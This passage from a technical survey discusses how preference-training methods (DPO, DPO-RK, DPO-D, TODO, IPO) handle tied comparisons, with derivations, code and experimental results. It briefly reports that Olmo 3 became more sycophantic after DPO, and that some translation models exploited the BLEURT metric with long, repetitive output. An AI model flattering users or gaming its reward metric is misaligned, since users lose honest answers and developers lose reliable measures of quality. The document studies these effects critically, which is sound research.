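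### The bias theorem and its correction

Liu and colleagues proved the Rao-Kupper result for coin flips in general form. They assume that people who have no tie option label their ties at random. A Bradley-Terry model that fits such data perfectly then learns the q above, the win probability plus half the tie probability. Setting σ(d̂) equal to this q and solving for the learned margin d̂ gives their Theorem 4.3:

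d̂ = d + b(d), where b(d) = log[ ( 2ν + (1 + ν²)e⁻ᵈ ) / ( 1 + ν² + 2νe⁻ᵈ ) ].

At d = 1 and ν = 3 the fraction is 9.68/12.21 = 0.793. Its logarithm is −0.23, which reduces the margin from 1 to 0.77, as before. The bias b(d) always has the opposite sign to d. As d grows, e⁻ᵈ approaches 0 and the fraction approaches 2ν/(1 + ν²), so the size of the bias never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)). This bound is 0.22 for ν = 2, 0.51 for ν = 3 and 0.96 for ν = 5. The Davidson model has no such bound, since with ν = 1 its shortfall is d/2 however large d becomes.

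A bias of 0.5 would be large next to the margins in real data. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 83.6% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset had average margins between −0.6 and 2.94. In their own simulation, though, the effect was small. They generated verdicts from a known reward, then trained one reward model on ties decided by coin flip and another on ties labeled as ties. On average, the coin-flip model's margins were 0.02 to 0.035 further from the true margins than the other model's.

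The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that judges without a tie option choose at random. A Rao-Kupper judge has an estimate of the difference even when it's too small to report. If the form has no tie option, that judge could go with the sign of the estimate, which favours the better response with probability σ(d). The forced choices would then follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with no bias. This is a good reason to ask judges which way they lean before having a script break the tie at random, although their answers help only if they have some sense of the difference.

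When judges choose at random, the theorem suggests replacing the loss for each pair with −log σ(d + b(d)), where d is the model's current margin. In the example, this loss is lowest when d + b(d) = 0.77, which happens at the true margin, d = 1. If the judges were following their leanings instead, the same correction would overshoot, to about 1.29.

Anyone who reimplements the method should check whether to add or subtract the bias. Liu and colleagues describe subtracting it from the current margin. The bias is negative when the margin is positive, so subtracting it increases the margin inside the loss, and training would stop at 0.58 in the example, further from the truth than with plain DPO. They also compare the method to DPO with an offset, where the winner has to lead by a set amount, and this comparison fits adding the bias.

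The correction helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the evidence is thin. On Anthropic's dataset, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained with plain DPO picked the recorded winner in 53.3% of test pairs. With the correction, the figure was 55.8% at ν = 2, 60.4% at ν = 5 and 59.6% at ν = 10. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ν = 5. Its answers beat plain DPO's in 55.8% of decisive verdicts with Llama 3 70B as judge, and in 53.7% with Qwen2 72B. They give no error bars and used no human judges.

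The best value of ν is also surprisingly high. It implies that equally good responses tie two thirds of the time, but when the researchers asked the two judge models about ties directly, Llama rated the responses equally good in 847 pairs and Qwen in 3,553, out of more than 160,000. The correction may therefore have helped for a reason other than hidden ties, such as keeping the gradient strong for longer.

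### One pair, one label

Coin flips and half-votes are equivalent only on average, though the calculations so far treat them as interchangeable. A training file contains one flip per tied pair, and every pass through the data reuses that result.

Suppose the coin picks "What kind of running are you interested in?" as the winner over the other clarifying question. Training on the pair then keeps pushing the margin up, and the pair still has a weight of 0.12 at d = 2. The pushes from different ties would mostly cancel if the model could only learn broad rules, such as "prefer shorter questions", but a large language model can use incidental details of each prompt to fit thousands of arbitrary labels separately. It then departs from the reference policy to learn something unrelated to quality.

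Picking the winner of a tie by a fixed rule can be worse than picking at random. If a script always marks the first-listed response as the winner, the model will learn to imitate whatever those responses have in common, such as the traits of an older model that generated them all.

A fresh coin flip on every pass would remove the fixed label but add noise to training. The half-vote loss uses the average of the two outcomes directly:

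L(d) = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) = log( e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) ).

The derivative of the half-vote loss is σ(d) − ½, which is zero only at d = 0. The second derivative, σ(d)σ(−d), is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum, and the loss there is log 2, or about 0.693. If the margin between the two questions reaches 2, the half-vote loss pushes it back down with weight 0.38, whereas the fixed label would push it further up. Both terms use the same d, so the model has to process the pair only once.

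At d = 0, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same under the trained model as under the reference policy. Tied pairs therefore keep the model close to the reference policy while clear pairs move it away, which is why Chen and colleagues describe ties as a form of regularisation.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, give some evidence that arbitrary winners harm plain DPO. They replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs whose responses had equal scores, then used several methods to train models on the resulting data. Their method estimates during training whether each label is right, reversed or a tie, and gives likely ties a loss that is smallest at zero margin. Its advantage over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 percentage points as the share of ties rose from 0 to 30%.

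That loss for ties is log(1 + e^|d|), which pulls harder than the half-vote because its weight is at least 0.5 even for tiny margins, where the half-vote's weight fades to zero. It contributes less to the method's gains than the correction for reversed labels does. On the ordinary data, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 59.0% to 57.6%, whereas removing the correction lowered it to 51.6%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons, including the ablations, and each came from a single run.

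### Label smoothing, robust DPO and IPO

Label smoothing applies a milder version of the split vote to every pair. It gives the recorded winner a vote of 1 − ε and the loser a vote of ε, so the loss is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(d) − ε · log σ(−d),

with its minimum at d = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 that is 2.20. A half-vote is label smoothing with ε = 0.5 on tied pairs and ε = 0 on the rest. Smoothing everything seems to be a poor substitute. In Cho and colleagues' main experiment, the label-smoothed model lost to plain DPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. This is evidence against smoothing clear pairs along with the ties, and has little bearing on half-votes for known ties.

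Robust DPO also assumes that a share ε of the labels are the wrong way round, but pushes in the opposite direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[ (1 − ε) · L(winner, loser) − ε · L(loser, winner) ] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss with the responses in the order shown. Over many labels, the subtraction cancels the effect of random reversals. On a single pair, it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's usual weight, or 0.125 when ε = 0.1, so the margin keeps growing at a steady rate and never settles. For a coin-flipped tie, the chance that the label is reversed is one half, and there the denominator is zero. Robust DPO is meant for clear preferences that someone recorded wrongly, and is no help when there was no preference to record.

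Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

( d/β − 1/(2β) )².

With IPO, each clear pair has a finite target, d = 1/2, and the loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches that value. If a coin flip decides the winner, IPO still moves the margin to 1/2 in an arbitrary direction, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Splitting the vote also works with IPO, because averaging the squared losses for the two possible winners puts the minimum at d = 0. More generally, weighting the two losses by q and 1 − q puts the minimum at d = q − 1/2.

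### Why developers usually filter

Many developers avoid ties by training only on pairs with a clear gap between the two responses. Chen and colleagues quote two examples from 2024. The Llama 3 team kept pairs in which annotators had marked one response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs with similar responses. The Qwen2 team sampled several responses per prompt and paired the one a reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest.

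Some recent open models go further and train on pairs constructed to differ in quality. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers paired usable responses with deliberately worse ones, on the principle that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs combined an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A GPT judge picked the winners in another 125,000, and 10,000 more were multi-turn conversations.

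Pairing a strong model's responses with a weak model's makes ties rare without a judge, but the trained model also learns whatever else distinguishes the two sources. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users, and training only on the strong-versus-weak pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the judged pairs.

Other teams keep the close pairs but soften their labels. For *Ministral 3* (2026), the developers sampled two responses from the model in training and had a reward model estimate the probability p that the first is better. The loss weights each response by its probability of being preferred, so the two responses get equal weight when p = 0.5, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when p = 0.9. How well this works depends on how accurate the reward model's probabilities are. Ordinary DPO is still used, though. *LLM-jp-4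 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with β = 0.5 on one chosen and one rejected answer per question.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines vote splitting with dropping. It counts each annotator's tie as half a vote for each response, calculates each response's share of the votes, and discards pairs split at exactly 0.5. If one of four annotators calls a tie and the others split two to one, the pair stays in with a 0.625 share for the majority response. If all four call a tie, the pair is discarded.

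One argument for filtering is that when two responses differ little, the gradient updates that raise the probability of one and lower that of the other become similar and interfere with each other. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes small models for reading scanned documents, makes this argument and also removes pairs in which both responses are poor, since neither is a reliable example.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) explains why poor winners are especially harmful. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so raising the probability of a bad response takes probability away from better ones. Before each pass through the data, the model being trained answers every prompt, and the method drops a pair if a reward model scores that answer above the recorded winner. Filtering would help with the 25 pairs in the audit that people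 marked "tie (bothbad)" if a script had picked winners for them. With half-votes those pairs do much less harm, because the loss never favours one bad answer over the other.

Experimental evidence also supports filtering. When Chen and colleagues added pairs of similar quality to translation and summarisation data, plain DPO performed worse. Each of these pairs still had a recorded winner, as plain DPO requires, so the result favours dropping ties over picking winners. It leaves open whether half-votes would do better than either.

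Two responses that tie on one criterion can also differ usefully on another. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to mathematical problems. The model scored 57.3% when trained on pairs with a correct winner and an incorrect loser, 57.1% when both solutions were incorrect, and 56.7% when both were correct, so pairs tied on correctness were almost as useful as the clear ones. However, pairs with an incorrect winner and a correct loser still gave 56.6%. Correctness therefore seems to have mattered little in this experiment, and the results can't show that ties in overall quality are useful.

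### Are the clearest pairs the best ones?

A clear gap may be good, but the largest gap may not be best. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the training pairs with the highest estimated influence, a related measure, were not the best. A pair's influence is how closely its gradient agrees with the average gradient on a separate validation set. A pair with high influence moves the model in the direction that the validation pairs favour.

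They did this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, then divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. Training on the low-influence third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed the average margin below zero, so the model was learning to prefer the wrong responses. Training on the high-influence third first lowered the test loss and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, where a few pairs get very large margins while the margins on many others shrink. Only training on the middle third steadily improved both measures.

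Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that are faster to compute. The first is the model's current reward margin, and the second is how much lower the loss on a pair is for another model, which they trained on the validation set. Scoring the pairs took five minutes, and the researchers kept only pairs in the middle range on both scores.

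With Llama-3.1-8B, training on the selected 64% of the data gave a win rate of 84.0% against the model before DPO, compared with 77.6% for the full data. Using an external reward model to choose which 64% to keep gave 82.7%, so a conventional filter achieved most of the gain. A random 64% gave 74.8%, and the discarded pairs alone gave 64.3%. With Qwen3-8B, the selected data gave 67.3%, the full data 61.4% and the discarded pairs 54.8%. All of these results are from the UltraFeedback test set, with a language model as judge.

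Influence differs from the quality gap between two responses. A pair can have low influence because its label is wrong or because its prompt is unlike those in the validation set. The middle range of the model's margins can also include pairs near d = 0, if the model hasn't yet learned what separates the responses. The choice of pairs also depends on the model, since Zhang and colleagues found that some help one model and harm another. A developer who filters by the current margin alone may therefore drop clear preferences the model hasn't learned yet and keep coin-flipped ties it has already memorised.

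## Training with the tie as a third outcome

Half-votes and coin flips fit ties into a loss that only models wins and losses. The alternative is to label the tied pairs and replace the Bradley-Terry probability in the loss with one from the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. Chen and colleagues did this with both models, naming the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. They published the work first in the 2024 preprint and then in a longer version at NeurIPS 2025. Guo and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper version under the name TODO (Tie-rank Oriented DPO).

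### The two losses

Both methods keep DPO's reward margin d and still train by maximum likelihood. The loss for a pair is the negative log probability that the tie model assigns to the recorded verdict. In a clear pair y₁ is the winner, while the order of the responses in a tied pair makes no difference.

With α = log ν, the DPO-RK losses are

clear pair: −log σ(d − α)

tied pair: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1).

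The DPO-D losses are

clear pair: log( 1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2νe^(−d/2) )

tied pair: log( 1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2νe^(−d/2) ) + d/2 − log(2ν).

In code, the only new input is a flag for ties:

```
d = beta * ((logp(y1) - logp_ref(y1)) - (logp(y2) - logp_ref(y2)))

if method == "DPO-RK":                     # needs nu > 1
    alpha = log(nu)
    loss = -logsigmoid(d - alpha)
    if tied:
        loss = loss - logsigmoid(-d - alpha) - log(nu^2 - 1)

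if method == "DPO-D":                      # needs nu > 0
    loss = logsumexp(0, -d, log(2 * nu) - d / 2)
    if tied:
        loss = loss + d / 2 - log(2 * nu)
```

The last term of each tied loss is constant when ν is fixed, so it does not affect the policy. A developer estimating ν during training has to keep the term, because without it a smaller ν would always lower the loss, and the estimate would drift to the value at which ties are impossible.

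The DPO-RK loss for a tied pair is the clear-pair loss applied twice, once with each response as the winner. Chen and colleagues note that on clear pairs alone, DPO-RK is the same as DPO with a fixed offset. Training code that already supports an offset can therefore implement DPO-RK by setting the offset to α and listing every tied pair twice, once in each order.

Guo and colleagues write TODO's loss for a tied pair as

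−log[ (e^(2α) − 1) / ( (1 + e^(d+α)) (1 + e^(−d+α)) ) ].

This is the DPO-RK loss written in a different form, since σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and ν = e^α. The clear-pair losses also match. TODO and DPO-RK differ in the threshold (α = 0.5 for TODO, log 3 ≈ 1.10 for DPO-RK) and in their experiments.

If the verdicts follow the chosen tie model and ν is correct, the average loss is lowest at the true margin. In the earlier Rao-Kupper example with d = 1, dropping ties gave a margin of 1.47 and using half-votes gave 0.77, whereas DPO-RK would give 1.

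### How hard each pair pulls

The gradient of each loss has the same form as DPO's,

−β · w · [ ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ],

with a different weight w. A positive weight makes a gradient descent step increase the margin, and a negative weight makes it shrink a positive margin. For a clear pair, w is σ(α − d) in DPO-RK and

( e⁻ᵈ + νe^(−d/2) ) / ( 1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2νe^(−d/2) )

in DPO-D. For a tied pair, w is σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) in DPO-RK, and the clear-pair weight minus one half in DPO-D. The table uses Chen and colleagues' settings of ν = 3 and ν = 1, and includes the half-vote for comparison.

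| Margin d | DPO, clear | Half-vote, tied | DPO-RK, clear | DPO-RK, tied | DPO-D, clear | DPO-D, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.52 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.29 | −0.67 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

Suppose training has reached d = 2 on the four-week running plan and, by accident, on the two clarifying questions as well. DPO's weight on the plan is down to 0.12, so it now raises that margin only slightly. DPO-RK and DPO-D still have weights of 0.29 and 0.27 on the plan, because a margin of 2 leaves a fair chance of a tie and the judge did not declare one. On the two questions, their weights are −0.67 and −0.23, which lower the margin.

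DPO-RK pushes the reward margin of a tied pair toward zero more strongly than DPO-D does. Its gradient with respect to the margin is about three times as large when the margin is near zero, and for very large margins its magnitude approaches 1, compared with one half for DPO-D. This makes DPO-RK suitable when judges call ties only on close pairs, but risky if some ties come from raters who didn't read the answers.

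As in DPO, a single clear pair has no finite target, so only the ties hold the margins down.

### DPO-D at ν = 1 is the half-vote in disguise

With ν = 1, the expression 1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2e^(−d/2) is the square of 1 + e^(−d/2). The Davidson probabilities then become

P(y₁ wins) = σ(d/2)², P(tie) = 2 · σ(d/2) · σ(−d/2).

These probabilities are the same as those from two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each at half the margin, where two votes for the same response make a win and a split makes a tie. The loss on a clear pair is −2 log σ(d/2), which is twice the DPO loss at half the margin. The loss on a tied pair is twice the half-vote loss at half the margin, minus the constant log 2.

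Halving the margin is the same as halving β, so the DPO-D loss with ν = 1 and β = 0.2 is twice the ordinary DPO loss with half-votes and β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues used the RMSProp optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so should largely cancel the factor of 2.

The paper doesn't present DPO-D this way, but the identity helps with the open question of whether half-votes beat dropping ties. Chen and colleagues ran DPO-D only at ν = 1, so all their DPO-D results are also results for half-votes at half the stated β. The identity also means a developer who is content with ν = 1 needs no new loss function. The two methods differ at any other value of ν.

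### Choosing the tie parameter

In both models, ν can be calculated from how often judges call two equally good responses a tie. Let t be the probability of a tie divided by the probability of a decisive verdict for such a pair. Setting the strengths equal in the formulas gives ν = 1 + 2t for Rao-Kupper and ν = t for Davidson.

| Tie rate for equally good responses | Odds t | ν, Rao-Kupper | Threshold α | ν, Davidson |
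|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% (TODO with α = 0.1) | 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 21.1% (closely matched models in Lee's data) | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 24.5% (TODO's main setting) | 0.32 | 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 50% (Chen and colleagues) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues say that their assumed 50% tie rate worked well enough without tuning ν, but that tuning would probably improve the results. The 21.1% comes from real votes on chatbots that are evenly matched overall. Such chatbots still give many unequal answers, so the tie rate for equally good answers should be higher, if those voters are a fair guide. In the audit, raters with a tie option tied on 20 of 100 pairs, which is a lower bound for the same reason. A more direct estimate would come from counting ties on pairs that are equal by design, such as an answer and a light rewording of it.

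How much does a wrong ν matter? Suppose judges tie on 21.1% of equally good pairs, and the developer assumes 50%. For a group of pairs with a true margin of 1, DPO-RK would settle at 1.44 and DPO-D at 1.57. The loss expects more ties than the data contain and takes their absence as a sign of a large quality gap. Picking the wrong model does similar damage. If the judges follow Rao-Kupper with ν = 3 and the developer trains DPO-D with ν = 1, the margin ends up at 1.54. In the reverse case it ends up at 0.66. These errors are as large as the one from dropping ties, so the extra machinery is no guarantee of a better margin. (Retuning β can absorb part of the error, since it stretches or shrinks all the log-probability gaps together.)

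Guo and colleagues chose α = 0.5 to keep the loss at the start of training, when d = 0, at most 1.0 on clear pairs and at most 1.5 on tied ones. Those limits allow values of α from about 0.45 to 0.54. The choice keeps the two kinds of pair in balance but isn't based on how judges behave.

The TODO experiments also showed that a large threshold α can break training. With α = 0.8, a Mistral-7B run on UltraFeedback without ties diverged, and with α = 1.2 three of four runs did. Chen and colleagues used α = 1.10 throughout their DPO-RK experiments and report no such failures. The difference is probably due to β, because the log-probability ratios of a clear pair must differ by α/β to overcome the threshold. TODO's experiments set β to 0.01, so α = 1.2 requires a gap of 120, while DPO-RK with β = 0.1 requires a gap of 11. A developer who trains with a very small β should probably start with a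 small α.

### Adding ties to translation and summarisation data

Chen and colleagues had no large dataset with human ties, so they constructed ties for three tasks. For Chinese–English translation, they generated 32 translations of each source sentence with the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The best and worst translations formed the clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs, half clear and half tied. The same procedure gave about 800 pairs for French–English.

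The third task was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B. The dataset has a human-chosen winner for every pair of summaries and doesn't mark ties. The researchers therefore trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin for each post as tied. This gave about 14,000 ties.

That last step looks circular, since it uses a DPO model to identify ties for training later DPO models. Chen and colleagues checked it by reversing the recorded winner in every tied pair. If the pairs are close, plain DPO should do about as well with the reversed winners. At β = 0.3, plain DPO beat human-written summaries 58.6% of the time with the original winners and 60.9% with the reversed ones, according to PairRM, a reward model that compares two texts. So the model learned nothing useful from the human choice of winner in these pairs. With the same pairs and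 β, DPO-RK's win rate was 68.0% and DPO-D's was 68.8%.

A model can score higher more easily if it is allowed to drift further from the reference policy, so each method was run at many values of β and judged on score and KL divergence together. The table gives each method's best score and the lowest KL divergence at that score. "Forced winners" means plain DPO on the same clear and tied pairs. For translation, the winner of each tie is the one with the slightly higher BLEURT score, and for summarization, it is the summary that the dataset lists as preferred. The table leaves out one collapsed run.

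| Task and score before training | Method | Best score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, BLEURT 61.6 | DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| | DPO, forced winners | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| | DPO-RK | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| | DPO-D | 67.1 | 13.3 |
| French–English, BLEURT 74.8 | DPO, clear pairs only | 76.5 | 10.7 |
| | DPO, forced winners | 76.4 | 8.5 |
| | DPO-RK | 76.6 | 13.3 |
| | DPO-D | 76.6 | 10.3 |
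| Summaries, win rate 37.5% | DPO, clear pairs only | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| | DPO, forced winners | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| | DPO-RK | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| | DPO-D | 71.5% | 54.1 |

The clearest result is for Chinese–English, where DPO-RK and DPO-D matched the best score of DPO trained on clear pairs, with less than half the KL divergence. Forcing a winner in tied pairs lowered the score by about half a point.

On summaries, the methods that model ties don't reach a higher peak win rate than DPO, but they do better close to the reference policy. Seven of their runs ended with a KL divergence between 6 and 23 and win rates from 64.8% to 68.8%. Three runs of DPO on clear pairs ended with a KL divergence between 5 and 27 and win rates from 59.0% to 63.7%. Each win rate comes from only 256 summaries, so a single comparison has a margin of error of about six points. The consistency across runs makes the advantage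 more believable than a single run would, though all the runs were evaluated on the same 256 posts.

The French–English data give little support, because the best scores are within 0.2 points of each other and the KL divergences are similar. At β = 1.2, DPO-RK's translations were also 1.57 times as long as the references, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference wording, was 24.4. DPO on clear pairs had a length ratio of 0.98 and a BLEU score of 38.8 at the same β. Chen and colleagues describe such long, repetitive output as a way of exploiting BLEURT, and suggest that a larger β or the use of ties prevents it. But DPO-RK used ties and a larger β here, and its length ratio grew as β increased. One DPO-D run, at β = 0.5, produced translations more than four times too long, although the runs at 0.3 and 0.7 were fine. With 800 pairs and one random seed, this may be instability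 rather than a property of the method, but it is still a reason to check output length after training with either loss.

### Why ties keep the model near its starting point

Even plain DPO with forced winners usually stayed closer to the reference policy when the data contained ties. The best policy for a given set of judges shows why. Training on many verdicts for the same pair brings the model's three probabilities into line with the judges'. Under the Davidson model, the probability of a win divided by that of a loss is eᵈ. Writing out d and solving for the policy gives Chen and colleagues' theorem:

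π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · [ P(y₁ wins) / P(y₂ wins) ]^(1/β).

When two responses are equally good, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same as under the reference policy. Plain DPO has the same optimum, as the special case ν = 0. The paper also gives a second form, which replaces the last factor with (2ν · P(y₁ wins)/P(tie))^(2/β), so the win and tie probabilities alone are enough to recover the margin. For example, with the earlier Davidson probabilities at d = 1, 2 log(2 × 0.387/0.470) gives the margin of 1.

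Including tied pairs can greatly reduce KL divergence. In Chinese–English translation at β = 0.5, the KL divergence was 51.0 for DPO on clear pairs, 15.5 for DPO with forced winners and 11.7 for DPO-RK. DPO-D had a KL divergence of 20.2, but its effective β was 0.25, so it should be compared with DPO on clear pairs at β = 0.2 and 0.3, where the KL divergence was 68.1 and 62.9.

The regularising effect isn't universal. In French–English translation at β = 0.5, forcing winners on tied pairs raised the KL divergence from 16.7 to 22.0. The theorem allows for this because it fixes only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Both can become much less likely without changing that ratio if the probability goes to some third text. The theorem also describes the average over many verdicts, while each tied pair in these experiments had a single fixed winner. How much regularisation a developer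 gets should depend on the share of ties. Half of the translation pairs were ties, compared with about 15% of the summary pairs, and Chen and colleagues saw a weaker effect on summaries.

Forcing a winner on tied pairs achieves this closeness but weakens what the model learns from clear pairs. In training on Chinese–English at β = 0.7, the margins on tied pairs hardly moved, and the margins on clear pairs grew much less than they did without ties. The gradient weights also stayed high, so training kept pushing the model toward verdicts it could not fit. DPO-RK and DPO-D give tied pairs a target the model can reach.

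### Telling ties from wins

A model that has learned to recognize ties should give unseen tied pairs a margin near zero. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied translation pairs from another year's test set. They used the Rao-Kupper model to predict the most probable verdict from each pair's margin.

| Training, β = 0.1 | Accuracy overall | On clear pairs | On tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
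| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, forced winners | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Always answering "tie" would score 50%, so DPO on clear pairs has learned fairly little about which pairs are close. Training on ties with forced winners accounts for about half of the improvement, which suggests that including ties in the training data matters as much as using the right loss for them. Under the Davidson rule, DPO on clear pairs scores 65.3% overall and DPO-D scores 73.8%.

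The margins behind these predictions differ even more. On tied pairs, DPO trained on clear pairs gave margins with a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13 means the model is practically certain of the winner, even though BLEURT scored the pair almost equally. The standard deviation was 4.8 with forced winners, 2.0 with DPO-D and 1.3 with DPO-RK. Some of this drop occurred because margins shrank overall. The average margin on clear pairs also fell, from 8.2 to 4.6 with DPO-D and 2.9 with DPO-RK. But the spread on ties fell much further, so tied and clear pairs became easier to tell apart.

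However, the baseline at β = 0.1 is poor. In the translation results, DPO on clear pairs collapsed at that β, with a KL divergence of 174 and translations three times the proper length. The earlier table omits this run. The comparison at β = 0.5 is fairer and shows the same pattern. DPO on clear pairs had an accuracy of 52.8% and a standard deviation on tied pairs of 9.4, while DPO-RK had 64.2% and 1.4.

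The classification rule also depends on ν. When judges tie on less than a third of equally good pairs, "tie" is never the most probable verdict, even at d = 0. With a tie parameter based on the 21.1% rate, the rule would therefore label every pair a win. A developer who wants to find ties with such a model can use the tie probability or the size of d instead.

### Other kinds of tie in the NeurIPS version

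The final paper adds experiments in translation and mathematics. In its abstract, Chen and colleagues claim better task performance than DPO in both, whereas in the preprint they had claimed only that ties do no harm. The new experiments also use different definitions of a tie. In the conference slides, they describe a Chinese–English dataset in which a pair counts as tied if metrics rank the two translations differently. After a search over β from 0.1 to 0.9, both tie methods beat DPO on all metrics.

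The mathematics experiment started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solves 70.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model answered each training problem eight times. If all eight answers were correct, two of them were chosen at random to form a tied pair. According to the slides, the improvement over DPO came from the model keeping more of its correct answers.

That explanation is plausible, because a problem with eight correct answers has no wrong answer to use as the loser. If the clear pairs set correct answers against incorrect ones, these easy problems are left out of DPO training, and nothing in the data prevents the model from getting worse on them. A tied pair trains the model to keep the ratio of the two solutions' probabilities at its original value. Tied pairs also add new prompts, so part of the gain could come from the prompts rather than the tie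 loss. Running plain DPO on the same pairs, with each tie counted as half a vote for each solution, would show how much.

### TODO, and the evidence from human ties

Guo and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and varied the share of ties from 0 to 30%, so every added tie replaced a clear pair. Chen and colleagues had instead added ties to the existing clear pairs, which is closer to the situation of a developer who already has both. In TODO's data, two responses with the same overall GPT-4 score count as tied, and plain DPO treats one of them as the winner.

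The next table shows the MT Bench score, which GPT-4 gives to answers in open-ended conversations on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average score on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Share tied | MT Bench, DPO | MT Bench, TODO | Average, DPO | Average, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| | 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
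| | 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| | 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0% | 6.69 | 6.74 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| | 10% | 6.52 | 6.67 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| | 20% | 6.73 | 6.91 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| | 30% | 6.71 | 6.69 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO scores higher than DPO in 15 of 16 comparisons. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model learns something extra from ties, but the table only weakly supports this. The largest gap, nearly five points on the Mistral average, occurs when the data contain no ties. TODO is then DPO with a fixed offset, so the gain has to come from the offset or from chance. Chance could explain much of it. DPO's average for Mistral goes from 66 to 71 and back to 66 as the share of ties rises, a pattern that no theory of ties predicts. On MT Bench, Mistral did best without ties under both methods, and Llama's best TODO score, with 20% ties, is only 0.17 above its score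 without ties.

The same experiments confirm the regularising effect on other models and data. Reward margins grew more slowly when the training set contained more ties, under both DPO and TODO, and the slowdown was stronger under TODO.

One experiment in the paper uses ties judged by people. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Chatbot Arena votes, first without ties and then with 17% ties. Accuracy on held-out clear pairs fell from 77.5% to 76.3% with DPO and rose from 76.8% to 78.5% with TODO. Those TODO figures match the runs with α = 0.1 in the paper's appendix, although the paper gives 0.5 as its setting. At α = 0.5, accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 77.9%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,500 pairs, which would have a margin of error of about two points, so the safest conclusion is that human ties did no harm under TODO. MT Bench scores also differed little between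 the methods. Adding ties raised them from 5.50 to 5.71 with DPO and from 5.69 to 5.78 with TODO at α = 0.5.

Human ties matter most for the 54 pairs left over from the audit, and they are messier than the ties in the translation data. Chen and colleagues treated the best and worst of 32 translations as a clear preference and the two closest as a tie, and left out the pairs in between. Real judges mostly see those in-between pairs, where a tie and a narrow win are both reasonable verdicts. The choice between the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, and the value of ν, would make a difference there. On the constructed ties, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about equally well. Since DPO-D at ν = 1 amounts to half-votes, a developer with a few dozen human ties can start with half-votes and a retuned β, then switch to DPO-RK once there are enough repeat judgments to estimate ν.

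## Using how much better one response is

When one judge calls a pair a tie and another calls it a narrow win, it helps to know how much better the judges think the winner is. Many annotation forms already collect this rating. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human comparisons, use seven levels from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 to +3 (significantly better). These labels are ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. DPO uses only the sign, so it treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same win and cannot represent 0, the middle level of the original scale.

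### What disappears when the grades merge

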